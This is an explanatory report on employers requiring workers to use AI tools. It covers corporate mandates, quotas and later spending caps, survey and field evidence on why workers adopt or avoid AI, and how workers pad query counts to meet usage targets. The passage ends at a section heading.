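# Requiring Workers to Use AI: Adoption, Skills and the Assessment of Competence

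## What employers require when they require AI

An AI mandate is an employer's rule or stated expectation that makes using AI tools part of a worker's duties. Mandates spread among technology companies in 2025 and reached the big consulting firms soon after. Some employers require only a training course, others count log-ins, and at least one chief executive has fired engineers who missed a deadline for setting up the software. By late 2026 several of the same companies were also rationing AI, so workers could be required to use the tools but limited in how much they used them.

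The tools fall into three groups. Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answer typed questions and draft text. Coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, write or complete code in a programmer's editor. Agents, such as Claude Code, take a goal and work through the steps on their own, reading files, running programs and correcting mistakes, while the worker checks on them occasionally or reviews the result at the end. Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a packaged change to a codebase that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it.

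Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Vendors commonly charge businesses by the token, which gives employers a ready-made measure of each worker's AI use and its cost. Agents can increase token use quickly, since one worker can leave several of them running for hours.

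### From encouragement to dismissal

At the mild end, an employer supplies AI tools and tells staff it hopes they will use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* reported that Google had no mandate in mid-2025 but expected people to work in the most efficient way, including by using AI. Candidates for its software jobs had AI tools available in the interview, and Ryan Salva, a senior director of product, said he would be surprised if they did not use them most of the time. Workers at such a company can choose not to use AI without breaking any rule, though doing so would take some courage.

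Compulsory training goes a step further by requiring workers to learn the tools, though it does not specify what they must do afterwards. Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 workers, ran perhaps the largest programme. Fortune (2026) reported that it had trained 550,000 people. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, had warned in 2025 that the firm would "exit" staff who could not adapt to AI.

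The best-known case of an employer stating that it expects AI use is a memo by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. Fortune (2025) reported that staff received it in late March 2025. Lütke posted it publicly on 7 April, saying it was already leaking. In it, he calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone" at the company, executives included. AI exploration was to dominate the prototype phase of projects. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

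Defenders of mandates still rely on Lütke's reasoning. The previous summer he had invited everyone to tinker with AI. Many did, but he came to think the invitation had been "too much of a suggestion." He argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, and that many give up when their first prompt disappoints them. On this view, an employer who leaves the matter to choice will see some people stop before they find out what the tool could do for them. Lütke's memo set no amount of use and named no penalty. He wrote only that he could not see opting out working.

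In June 2025, Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, told managers in an email that "using AI is no longer optional" and compared it to collaboration and effective communication. *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) relays Business Insider's account of the email. Managers were to make AI use part of their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact" (HR Grapevine, 2025), and the company was considering a formal metric for the next fiscal year. Liuson ran one division, although people often cite her email as a rule for all of Microsoft. Her division makes GitHub Copilot, one of the products whose use she was urging.

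A usage quota requires a set amount of AI use, such as a number of queries or tokens a month. Accenture came close to one in February 2026, when it began to collect weekly log-ins to its AI tools for some senior employees. The count had consequences, but no required number of log-ins has become public, so it falls short of a true quota. That spring, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. This was his opinion, and Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most AI runs, benefits from heavier use. Some companies were moving in the same direction, including Amazon and Meta, which had leaderboards that ranked employees by tokens consumed.

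Employers can in effect require AI by setting output targets that assume workers will use it. Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told 250 workers in 2025 that he expected them to double or triple their output and to try to automate their own jobs. A worker could in principle triple output by hand, but in practice meeting the target requires AI, so the employer doesn't have to check log-ins. That April, Natalie Glance, chief engineering officer of the language-learning company Duolingo, set out a similar expectation in gentler terms. She told her team that AI should be the default way to solve a problem and that productivity expectations would rise as AI took on more of the work.

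Accenture used log-in data in promotion decisions. *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (The Irish Times, 2026), which carried the Financial Times' report, describes an internal email telling associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. Use of the firm's key tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" that summer. The rule did not apply to staff in 12 European countries, the division that handles US federal contracts, or certain joint ventures. Executives at the large accounting and consulting firms said that senior people were harder to persuade to use AI than juniors, which helps explain why the rule targeted senior staff. Two people familiar with the change claimed that some of the tools were "broken slop generators." Fortune reported that KPMG and Ring were also tying AI use to advancement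 or pay. A Meta spokesperson disputed that the company does so, saying that its reviews are based on the impact workers achieve with the tools and not on how much they use them.

Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange based in the United States, fired some engineers who had not set up AI coding tools by a deadline. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published that August, reports what its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said about the firings on a podcast. After the company bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, Armstrong heard that getting every engineer started might take several quarters. He posted a message giving them until the end of the week and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who had not done it. Some had a good reason, such as a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," he said. This was the harshest penalty in any of these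 cases, but the requirement was one of the lightest, since Armstrong had asked engineers only to set the tools up and had told them they need not use them daily until they had some training. He did not say how many were fired, and the company did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

Most employers combine several of these measures. Shopify's memo includes a stated expectation, a review question and a hiring rule. The hiring rule may have been the most forceful of the three, because a team that cannot justify a new hire has to find another way to handle the work.

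### What the companies changed afterwards

Duolingo was the first to soften its position. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, look for AI skills in hiring and consider AI use in performance reviews. Customers threatened to leave. Three weeks later he wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that hiring was continuing at the same speed. He still pressed staff to use AI, adding that the sooner they learned to, the better off the company would be.

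The larger shift came in 2026, mostly because of cost. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that token costs at the companies she advised were doubling almost every other month. As an example, she said that spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month. Uber used up its annual AI coding budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the companies that imposed limits. Amazon closed its leaderboard at the end of May, and a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI for the sake of using it.

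Microsoft followed in July. Each division now has a token budget, employees can see their own spending, and the default model for internal use is a cheaper one. Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, wrote in an email explaining the change that "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" (Moore, 2026). The word is slang for running up token use for its own sake. According to a fuller account of the email in IT之家's *微软为内部“AI热”降温* (2026), he added that Microsoft wanted to get more out of each token and did not want to slow its move to "AI first." In August, TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reported that some employees were spending between $10,000 and $28,000 a month. Fourteen months after Liuson's email, AI was still not optional at Microsoft, but employees had to account for what they spent on it.

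Accenture's change drew the most mockery, since the firm advises its clients to invest heavily in AI. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal announcement that, from 1 October 2026, the firm would centrally fund only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Anything above that had to come from a project's budget. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one reported losing access altogether. Accenture rejected the word "cap." In a statement to Forbes, quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), it called reports of a "firm limit" incorrect and described the $29 as an illustration of one part of the funding. Waterschoot thinks a basic allowance with project money on top is a sensible design, and he has a point. The allowance does not strictly contradict the promotion rule, because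 that rule counted log-ins, which cost next to nothing, and the tools named in the reporting were the firm's own platforms rather than Claude. But together the two policies push a senior manager towards frequent, cheap use of in-house tools, whatever the work calls for.

By September 2026, Lütke was objecting to what he called "slop grenades" at Shopify. Osmonbekov (2026) summarises his point as being that AI was helping employees produce more, but the work was so poor that colleagues lost time fixing it. At the start of November, Dobler (2026), in *Tobi Lütke*, reported him as saying that the AI question in the review form had never counted. In August, however, 听雨 (2026), in *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, had reported that Shopify rewarded heavy AI users in reviews and criticised people who abstained, which is hard to reconcile with Lütke's statement. Lütke is better placed to know how his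 company used the answers, but he also has a reason to play down the pressure. Either way, employees who read the 2025 memo had good reason to think the question mattered.

Coinbase moved in the opposite direction. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut about 14% of its staff, citing volatile markets as well as AI, and organize the remaining employees around AI skills. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Cut 14% of Staff, Citing Volatile Markets and AI* (2026) reported that some teams might consist of one person doing the work of an engineer, designer and product manager. The layoffs were not punishments for refusing to use a tool, but they made it much riskier to lack AI skills than Armstrong's Saturday meeting had.

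Few of these reversals let workers choose whether to use AI. The companies cut the amount of AI they would pay for but still required workers to use it. Some commentators think even the cuts are a mistake. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues that a company can recover from overspending on AI by the next quarter but cannot recover from being left behind.

### How common mandates are

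The broadest figure comes from a weak source, AI Resume Builder, which sells résumé software. It reported in September 2025 that 58% of 1,295 companies required "a certain number of employees" to use AI tools. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* covered the result. The company has a commercial interest in the finding, since people who believe that employers demand AI skills are likelier to buy help with a résumé. The bigger problem is the wording, which counts a firm that requires five programmers out of 10,000 staff to use an assistant the same as a firm that requires everyone to. The figure shows that most companies in the sample required at least some employees to use AI, but not how many workers are under a mandate or how strict the mandates are.

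ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad* cites a CompTIA finding that roughly a third of companies require staff to complete AI courses. CompTIA sells technology training and certificates, so it too gains from a high number, though completing a course is at least a clear thing to ask about. Required training is rarer here than required use in the first survey, although one would expect the milder requirement to be more common. The most likely explanation is the first survey's loose wording, but some employers may demand use without teaching it.

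Another survey often cited in this discussion measures use instead of compulsion. GitHub, which sells Copilot, found that 92% of 500 US programmers at large companies were already using AI coding tools. If that is even roughly right, most programmers in such firms took up the tools without a deadline like Armstrong's. A mandate would mainly affect the holdouts, and how much and for what purposes everyone else uses AI. There is much less evidence from outside software. The named cases come from technology and consulting firms whose executives publish memos or whose employees leak them, and a hospital or an insurer with a similar rule would be far less likely to make the news.

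### Three questions that the argument runs together

Public debate about mandates tends to merge the questions of whether the tool helps, whether workers should use it, and whether the employer should compel them to. People can answer yes to one and no to another, and many of the disputes above are about only one.

Whether a tool helps is a question of fact, and the answer depends on the task, the tool and the person. The Accenture staff who called their firm's tools slop generators were judging those tools, and might have gladly used a better product. Mandates usually cover particular tools, not AI in general. Microsoft reportedly planned in May 2026 to withdraw most of its engineers' licences for Claude Code, a rival's product, and move them to its own Copilot. An engineer who had found Claude Code helpful would have learned little from that about whether Copilot would help.

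A tool can help with a task and still not be worth using. It can speed up one part of a job and spoil another, or save the author an hour but add two hours to the reviewer's work, as Lütke complained in September. In *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI*, Forrester agrees that employees should apply AI to the tasks that benefit from it, but rejects the memo's word "reflexive" and says people should be judicious about when they use it. This is advice about good work, which people could follow with or without a mandate.

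Requiring workers to use AI needs its own justification, because someone can believe that AI helps and that workers should use it, and still think that an order is the wrong way to get them to. ITPro columnist Ross Kelly takes roughly this view. He compares AI mandates to return-to-office orders and argues that encouragement works better than punishment, but he makes an exception for compulsory training. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, adds that AI will spread through workplaces with or without mandates, because vendors are building it into software that people already use.

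An employer can also have reasons to require AI use that do not depend on productivity gains. Roy Akerman, an executive at the security company Silverfort, likes mandates because they steer people towards approved tools. Joshua Brown, the security chief at Spektrum Labs, fears that the pressure will have the opposite effect, and that employees seeking a good review will use whatever works, approved or not. He advises employers to name the result they want, asking, "Use more AI to do what?"

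Lütke's argument from practice is the strongest attempt to connect the three. If the benefit appears only after long use, a worker's early judgement that the tool does not help is unreliable, and so is a decision not to use it based on that judgement. The employer, who can see what practised users achieve, has a reason to override both. The argument depends on claims that the memo asserts but does not demonstrate: that the skill takes long practice, that reluctant workers would acquire it if ordered to use AI, and that the practised users were not already better workers.

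Employers who require AI use also point out that they pay for the tools and are accountable to customers for the results, and that a competitor may not wait several quarters for everyone to accept AI. Critics reply that a mandate is more likely to get workers to log in than to do good work, and that colleagues end up fixing the bad work. They add that the people doing a job often know best where a tool is useful, and that token budgets don't include the harm to workers who lose a skill or never gain it.

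## Why workers leave AI tools unused, and whether compulsion changes that

Lütke's claim that people learn AI only by using it a lot is one piece of a longer argument for mandates. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The tool would help workers with at least part of their job.
2. Many of them will still not take it up, because learning costs time now and pays off later, because using AI may look like weakness, or because they fear showing that software can do their job.
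3. A requirement gets them past these obstacles.
4. Once they have the habit, they keep it without the requirement.

If all four are true, an employer could impose a mandate for a few months, lift it and leave almost everyone better off. If the habit does not last, the employer has to enforce the rule for as long as it wants workers to use the tools. And if workers hold back for reasons an order does not address, the mandate may increase log-ins but change little else.

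### How much workers stand to gain

Most people who use AI at work think it helps them. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, about 80% of users said AI made them more productive, and two-thirds said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work.

The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from Denmark. In late 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, from accountancy to teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour a week. Controlled experiments in some of the same occupations often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard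 think the experiments picked the occupations that gain most, and that many workers lack the support that participants in experiments get. The tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so the saving is probably larger now.

Averages over users are a poor guide to the people who do not use AI, who are the people a mandate targets. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later analysis of the same survey, sets out a simple model of the problem. If workers take up AI according to how much they gain from it, any push that widens use will draw in people who gain less. The last workers to comply with a mandate would then be those with the least to gain, and some of them would be right to abstain. Lütke would answer that the holdouts have misjudged the tool because they never practised enough. A team can include both kinds of non-user, and a rule that covers everyone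 treats them alike.

Workers also have less reason to learn an AI tool if they don't share in the gains. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users put at least some of the time they saved into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on users' earnings larger than 2%. So a worker who gets through the difficult learning period can expect more work and, so far, about the same pay. Even a worker who judges the tool accurately could reasonably decide not to bother.

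### Why workers hold back

Many workers take up AI without being pushed to. Among European respondents to the public-sector survey, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted it. Frontline staff were slightly more likely to use it than other respondents (71% against 64%), although people often expect them to lag.

Many people who believe an AI tool would help them still don't use it. In their first Danish survey, from late 2023, Humlum and Vestergaard found that among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks (*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, 2024). The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time the tool could save. According to *ChatGPT in the workplace*, their own summary of the work, this changed workers'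 beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later, but it had little effect on whether they used the tool. Employers who keep telling staff how much time AI saves will therefore probably not increase its use much.

The Danish workers' two main reasons for not using ChatGPT were employer restrictions and a need for training. An employer can fix both without requiring anyone to use the tool. Outright bans had become rare by late 2024, when about 6% of employers in the second survey prohibited chatbots, but uncertainty about the rules has lasted longer. Only 8% of British respondents in the public-sector survey had heard of the government's framework for using generative AI, which had come out just over a year earlier.

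Learning to use AI tools takes time, with or without training. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) ran workshops with 15 user experience designers and researchers, who work on how a product looks and behaves for the people who use it. The participants described a lot of work that nobody counted, including repeated prompting, checking for errors and what one called "hidden trials" before the tools produced anything usable. Two said that the constant checking could add to their workload. Some of this effort shrinks with practice, but the checking may not shrink much, and in that case compulsory practice will not remove it.

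Workers may also worry about how others will see their AI use. Reif (2024) asked 497 people to imagine using either an AI tool or a dashboard tool and to predict how others would see them. Those who imagined using AI expected to seem lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and her later experiments suggest that observers do judge AI users harshly. This is the strongest argument for compulsion, because using AI can signal that a worker needs help when it is optional but not when everyone has to use it. Workers who were hiding their use can then stop.

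Workers' fear of being automated is harder to remove with a mandate, because a mandate doesn't make the fear less reasonable. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and organisations at Stanford, describes paralegals at a law firm who asked whether the firm would merge or replace their group in a few years if they became more productive now. One designer in the workshops, an AI enthusiast who had automated much of his workflow, worried that his bosses would now see him as easy to replace. At a company like Shopify, where teams must show that AI cannot do a job before they can hire for it, staff have a good reason to keep quiet about what AI can do.

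It is unclear how common the fear is. Few of the Danish workers said that worries about their jobs kept them from using ChatGPT. But that was in 2023, when the tools were much weaker, and an hour-long interview may reveal things that a questionnaire misses. The fear can also push people towards AI. One of the designers used it because they thought people who don't use AI will lose out to people who do.

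Some refusals fit none of these explanations. A consultant in the same workshops said of colleagues who avoided AI on ethical grounds, "we literally have to push them to use it." More practice would not resolve their objection, so the argument from under-adoption does not apply to them.

### What encouragement achieves without an order

The best evidence on how take-up varies with what employers do comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation who were similar in age, gender and experience. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer only encouraged use, 76% had used one and 18% did so daily. Where it only offered training, 69% had used one, and where it only provided a company chatbot, 57% had. Where employers did all three, 93% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily.

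An earlier version of the analysis compared workplaces only by whether they encouraged use, and found adoption of 83% with encouragement and 47% without. The gap between men and women was about 12 percentage points without encouragement and 5 with it, so encouragement seems to reach some people who would otherwise hold back.

Surprisingly, encouragement was associated with more use than either a company chatbot or a course, although it costs almost nothing. Users whose employers encouraged them also reported larger benefits, whereas under the simple model we would expect smaller ones as less suited workers began using the tools. Perhaps permission to experiment makes people better at using the tools, or perhaps employers encourage AI where it already works well.

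Humlum and Vestergaard treat these comparisons as descriptive because employers decided for themselves whether to encourage use. Some evidence suggests a real effect. A firm's observable characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, and the pattern holds after accounting for each worker's detailed mix of tasks. But the data would not capture a keen manager or an already enthusiastic team, either of which could raise both encouragement and use.

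The survey predates the mandates of 2025, so even if the whole effect is real, it is an effect of encouragement. The survey suggests that a mandate could add very little first use in workplaces that combined encouragement, a tool and training, where only 7% of workers had never used a chatbot. A mandate could add much more where the employer had done nothing, and more people did try the tool when a Chinese medical-device firm introduced one. But such an employer could still try encouragement, a tool and training first. Regular use has more room to grow, since even the best-supported workplaces had only 28% daily users, though it is not obvious that daily use is right for everyone else.

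Mandates also vary in how closely they dictate the way people use AI, and some experimental evidence suggests that close direction can backfire. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a Fortune 500 retailer, who all had the same AI tool. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, required some employees to follow a structured protocol for using the AI jointly in pairs. These employees produced lower-quality documents than colleagues who used the tool as they liked. The protocol prescribed a particular way of working and was not a general order to use AI, so the result bears on mandates only indirectly.

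In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied 20 software engineers, 16 of whom said their companies gave them incentives to use AI. Some had to use particular tools regularly. Six described a subtle loss of control over their own work because management presented AI use as a given. Others worked at companies that barred AI agents to protect confidential data.

### What happened when earlier software was compulsory

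Employers have required staff to use new software for decades, and much of the research on the results starts from the technology acceptance model. In this model, the more useful and easy to use people think a system is, the more they intend to use it. That intention predicts actual use well when people can choose, but when use is required, nearly everyone uses the system as much as the rule demands, so intention explains little of the variation in use between workers.

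Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis, in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), followed workers in four organisations that were introducing new systems, two where use was voluntary and two where it was compulsory. They questioned workers before the launch, one month after it and three months after it. What bosses and colleagues wanted directly affected workers' intentions to use the system only where use was compulsory, and even there the effect had faded by three months, when workers had their own experience of the system to rely on.

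Susan Brown and colleagues, in *Do I Really Have To?* (2002), studied bank employees who were required to use a new system. Ease of use affected their intentions more than usefulness did, the reverse of the usual pattern. That makes sense, since people who have to use a system anyway mostly care how hard it is to use. Brown and colleagues warned employers not to ignore attitudes just because everyone complies. Resentful users can delay, do the minimum or work around the system.

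Workers can do the minimum more easily with a chatbot than with a banking system. A payment has to go through the bank's software, so even a reluctant clerk ends up using it properly. Karunakaran points out that generative AI has few built-in functions, and that people discover what it is good for by using it in their own work. An employer can order people to log in, but it is much harder to order them to find uses for the tool. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that some employers now require workers to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. A worker can meet either requirement without learning anything. Two Harvard professors interviewed for Human Resources Director's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (2026) also distinguish compliance from adoption.

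### The productivity pressure paradox

Output targets have a different weakness, which Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) call the "productivity pressure paradox" in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*. Their study distinguishes the influence of the worker from that of the workplace better than most.

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 54 developers at a large multinational software company where GitHub Copilot was the approved tool. The developers were matched in 27 pairs with the same manager, job title, level, country and main programming language, but one member of each pair used Copilot far more than the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the median frequent user opened it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the frequent user how they had dealt with the obstacles their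 teammate described.

Frequent and infrequent Copilot users ran into the same difficulties, mainly in writing good prompts and finding suitable tasks. But frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague who needed guidance, tried it on many kinds of work and broke a task into smaller pieces when it failed. Infrequent users more often saw it as a better search box and gave up sooner. One let the agent change about 15 files, got some compile errors and went back to doing the job by hand. A teammate with similar trouble had learned to explain the problem, what he had tried and where it had failed, instead of typing search terms.

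This supports Lütke's observation that people quit after an early disappointment, but the interviews also show how pressure from managers can make quitting more likely. Managers see that developers have AI tools and expect more output, and deadlines tighten. Learning to use the tools well would slow developers down for a while, and they no longer have time for that, so they return to familiar methods. Their skill does not develop, the expected gains do not appear, and the pressure continues. One developer called this a "chicken or egg problem" because he needed to spend productive time on prompting before prompting could save him any. Another said he kept meaning to learn the tool once he had finished his current task.

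Kaufman's demand that Fiverr's staff double or triple their output could start this cycle. A worker who already uses AI well might meet the demand, but one who does not has to find time to learn while producing twice as much.

Pressure may well hold down use across a team, but it cannot be the only reason that one member lags behind another, because both members of each matched pair worked for the same manager and one had learned the tool anyway. One developer set aside a whole day to explore it. The study also has limits. The company strongly favoured AI, the people who agreed to talk may differ from those who declined, and anyone who relied on a different AI tool would have counted as an infrequent user. Miller and colleagues say that interviews cannot establish cause. Coding tools have also changed a lot since spring 2025, and an agent that needs less careful prompting would shorten the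 learning period, though someone would still have to learn to check its work.

The developers found fairly modest support useful. Some teams had three to five days a semester for learning. Others valued a colleague who shared his screen and showed how to do a task that the whole team did often. General courses helped less, and one developer, who in some weeks got ten or more invitations to AI sessions, felt like skipping them all. Miller and colleagues recommend protected time, such as "AI Fridays," and one or two experts per team who spend a tenth of their hours helping others. Messages from managers helped some people, including one infrequent user who had decided to try again because of them. Others were tired of being told, without examples, that AI would solve everything.

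Peck (2026) reported in *AI's anti-change agents* in November that companies were spending billions on access to AI tools, but that most had not figured out what to do next.

### Faster work or better work

Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College studied what managers tell workers AI is for. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (October 2026) describes the two parts of their research. In the first, they interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. People who had to use AI said it had stripped their work of meaning, which sapped their motivation to learn. One was reluctant to learn new job skills because they might be out of date within a month.

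For the second part, the researchers spent nearly two years watching two divisions of the law firm that were almost identical in practice area, size, pay and promotion structure. Both had the same tool for drafting contracts and non-disclosure agreements, which the researchers call LawBot. In one division, the manager presented it as a way to draft documents faster. The paralegals there used it only for their existing tasks, and some felt like "just another cog in the machine." In the other, the manager asked the paralegals which tasks they found most boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. They began using LawBot for legal research and case analysis, swapped tips and pressed to attend strategy meetings. They used the tool 58% more than the first group and experimented with it 70% more.

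The two divisions also handled mistakes differently. Karunakaran says that people in the first lost interest after LawBot produced one or two wrong contract clauses, while people in the second tried to understand why it made things up and where it was reliable. Miller and colleagues found the same contrast between infrequent and frequent users. Here it varied with the manager's approach, which suggests that persistence is not just a matter of personality.

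The wording may not explain the 58%, because the second division also got formal training, weekly lunches to share what people had learned, sessions with the vendor, mentoring and time each week to explore. Any of these might have raised use even without the promise of interesting work. Karunakaran himself says that without the support, employees see that promise as "little more than cheap talk." The study is therefore better evidence for the whole package than for the framing. It also covered only two divisions, with two managers, and nobody assigned the approaches at random.

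Employers who require AI use and promise workers better tasks have to take those tasks from somewhere, which can also conflict with other people's interests. When paralegals at the firm tried to take on legal research and join client meetings, junior attorneys objected that this was their work. The firm had redesigned the paralegals' jobs without considering the attorneys'.

### Whether the habit lasts

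The evidence here is limited. None of these studies followed workers after an employer lifted a requirement. The companies that cut their AI spending in 2026 don't provide that evidence either, because most still expected workers to use AI.

The closest thing to a test comes from the same law firm. Other divisions copied the message about more interesting work, and at first it succeeded. But they kept judging paralegals mostly by how many cases they completed, and use declined. "There's often a lot of early adoption, followed by a drop-off," Karunakaran said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026). The paralegals had tried the tool, and some had done more advanced work with it. A mandate is supposed to provide that experience, but it was not enough to keep them using the tool when their evaluations rewarded something else.

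Venkatesh and Davis's results offer some hope for a temporary mandate. If the boss's influence fades after a few months and workers come to judge the tool by their own experience, a requirement could start a habit that lasts because the tool has proved useful. By the same reasoning, workers who are disappointed by the tool in those months will stop using it as soon as the employer stops checking.

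## Usage quotas and how workers meet them

An employer that requires AI use needs some way to check that workers comply, and the easiest is to count how much they use it. The software and the vendor's bill already supply the numbers, and the same measure can be applied to a paralegal and an engineer. According to LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026), large companies face enormous pressure to prove that the millions they spend on AI are paying off, and token counts give their leaders a single figure that covers thousands of engineers.

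In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's software engineers that the company had sometimes fallen back on token use and tool adoption as metrics because long-term outcomes can arrive late, are difficult to measure and are hard to separate from other trends.

A query is an input to a worker's job, so the number of queries is at best a rough measure of results. The count rises by one whether the answer saves an hour or nobody reads it. The measure gets worse when employers attach rewards or penalties to it, because workers can easily make more queries.

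### Why a rewarded count goes wrong

Economists and managers call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When queries aren't rewarded, people mostly make them because they want the answers, so a high count is some evidence that the tool is useful. A reward gives people a second reason to make queries, so the count can rise without any increase in useful work. Raising a measured number this way is called gaming.

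Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a measured task and an unmeasured one draw on the same limited attention, a bigger bonus for the measured task pulls effort away from the other.

In an extreme version of the model, the worker cares only about total effort and is willing to put in a certain amount for a flat wage. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the effort however the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes the worker put all the effort into it. An employer that needs both tasks done therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure one of them perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why it might be a mistake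 to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

Under an AI mandate, the measured task is making queries, and the unmeasured tasks include checking the answers, helping colleagues, and working out where the tool is useful. A quota hurts the unmeasured tasks if, as the model assumes, they compete with queries for workers' attention. If making queries instead teaches people something that makes the rest of their job easier, rewarding queries could improve both. Much of the argument between defenders and critics of quotas is about which of these is closer to the truth.

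### What a simple rule predicts

Suppose a worker has *n* useful queries to make in a month and the employer sets a monthly quota of *T*. If the worker makes those queries and then fills the rest of the quota with filler, the number of filler queries is max(0, *T* − *n*). With *n* = 80, a quota of 200 produces 120 filler queries and a quota of 100 produces 20. If each filler query takes a minute, the higher quota wastes two hours a month. The table applies this formula to four imaginary workers.

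| Queries worth making | Count under a quota of 200 | Filler | Count under a quota of 100 | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 150 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Workers with fewer than *T* useful queries gain nothing from adding filler beyond *T*, so their counts should bunch at exactly *T*. Under the quota of 200, the first three workers have the same count, although one has no use for the tool and another uses it several times a day. The employer can therefore no longer use the counts to tell apart the workers it was worried about.

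The rule also predicts that lowering a quota removes filler queries without reducing useful ones. It assumes that everyone complies and that *n* stays fixed. A defender of quotas would object to the second assumption, since a mandate is meant to help people discover more uses for the tool.

### The medical-device company

The best evidence on how workers meet a quota comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China, under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. The researchers had the text and time of every query employees made.

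On 1 March 2025 the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration. It ran on DeepSeek language models that the company had adapted to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by hand. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

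On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered employees to submit at least 200 queries each a month. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning. Those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once then rose sharply, to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. This was the mandate's clearest success, although about two in five employees had still not tried the assistant after three months under the rule.

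The way people reached 200 queries was less encouraging. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7% to 8% in the final days.

Gong and colleagues also used a language model to classify whether each query related to the employee's job, and its classifications agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. They found that 31% of queries were either unrelated to work or word-for-word repeats of a query the same employee had already sent that month.

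That 31% probably understates the filler, because the test counts a query as work-related even if the employee already knows the answer. It may also include a few genuine queries, since people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. But the repeats clustered near the deadline, which suggests that most were made to meet the quota.

### What disappeared when the quota fell

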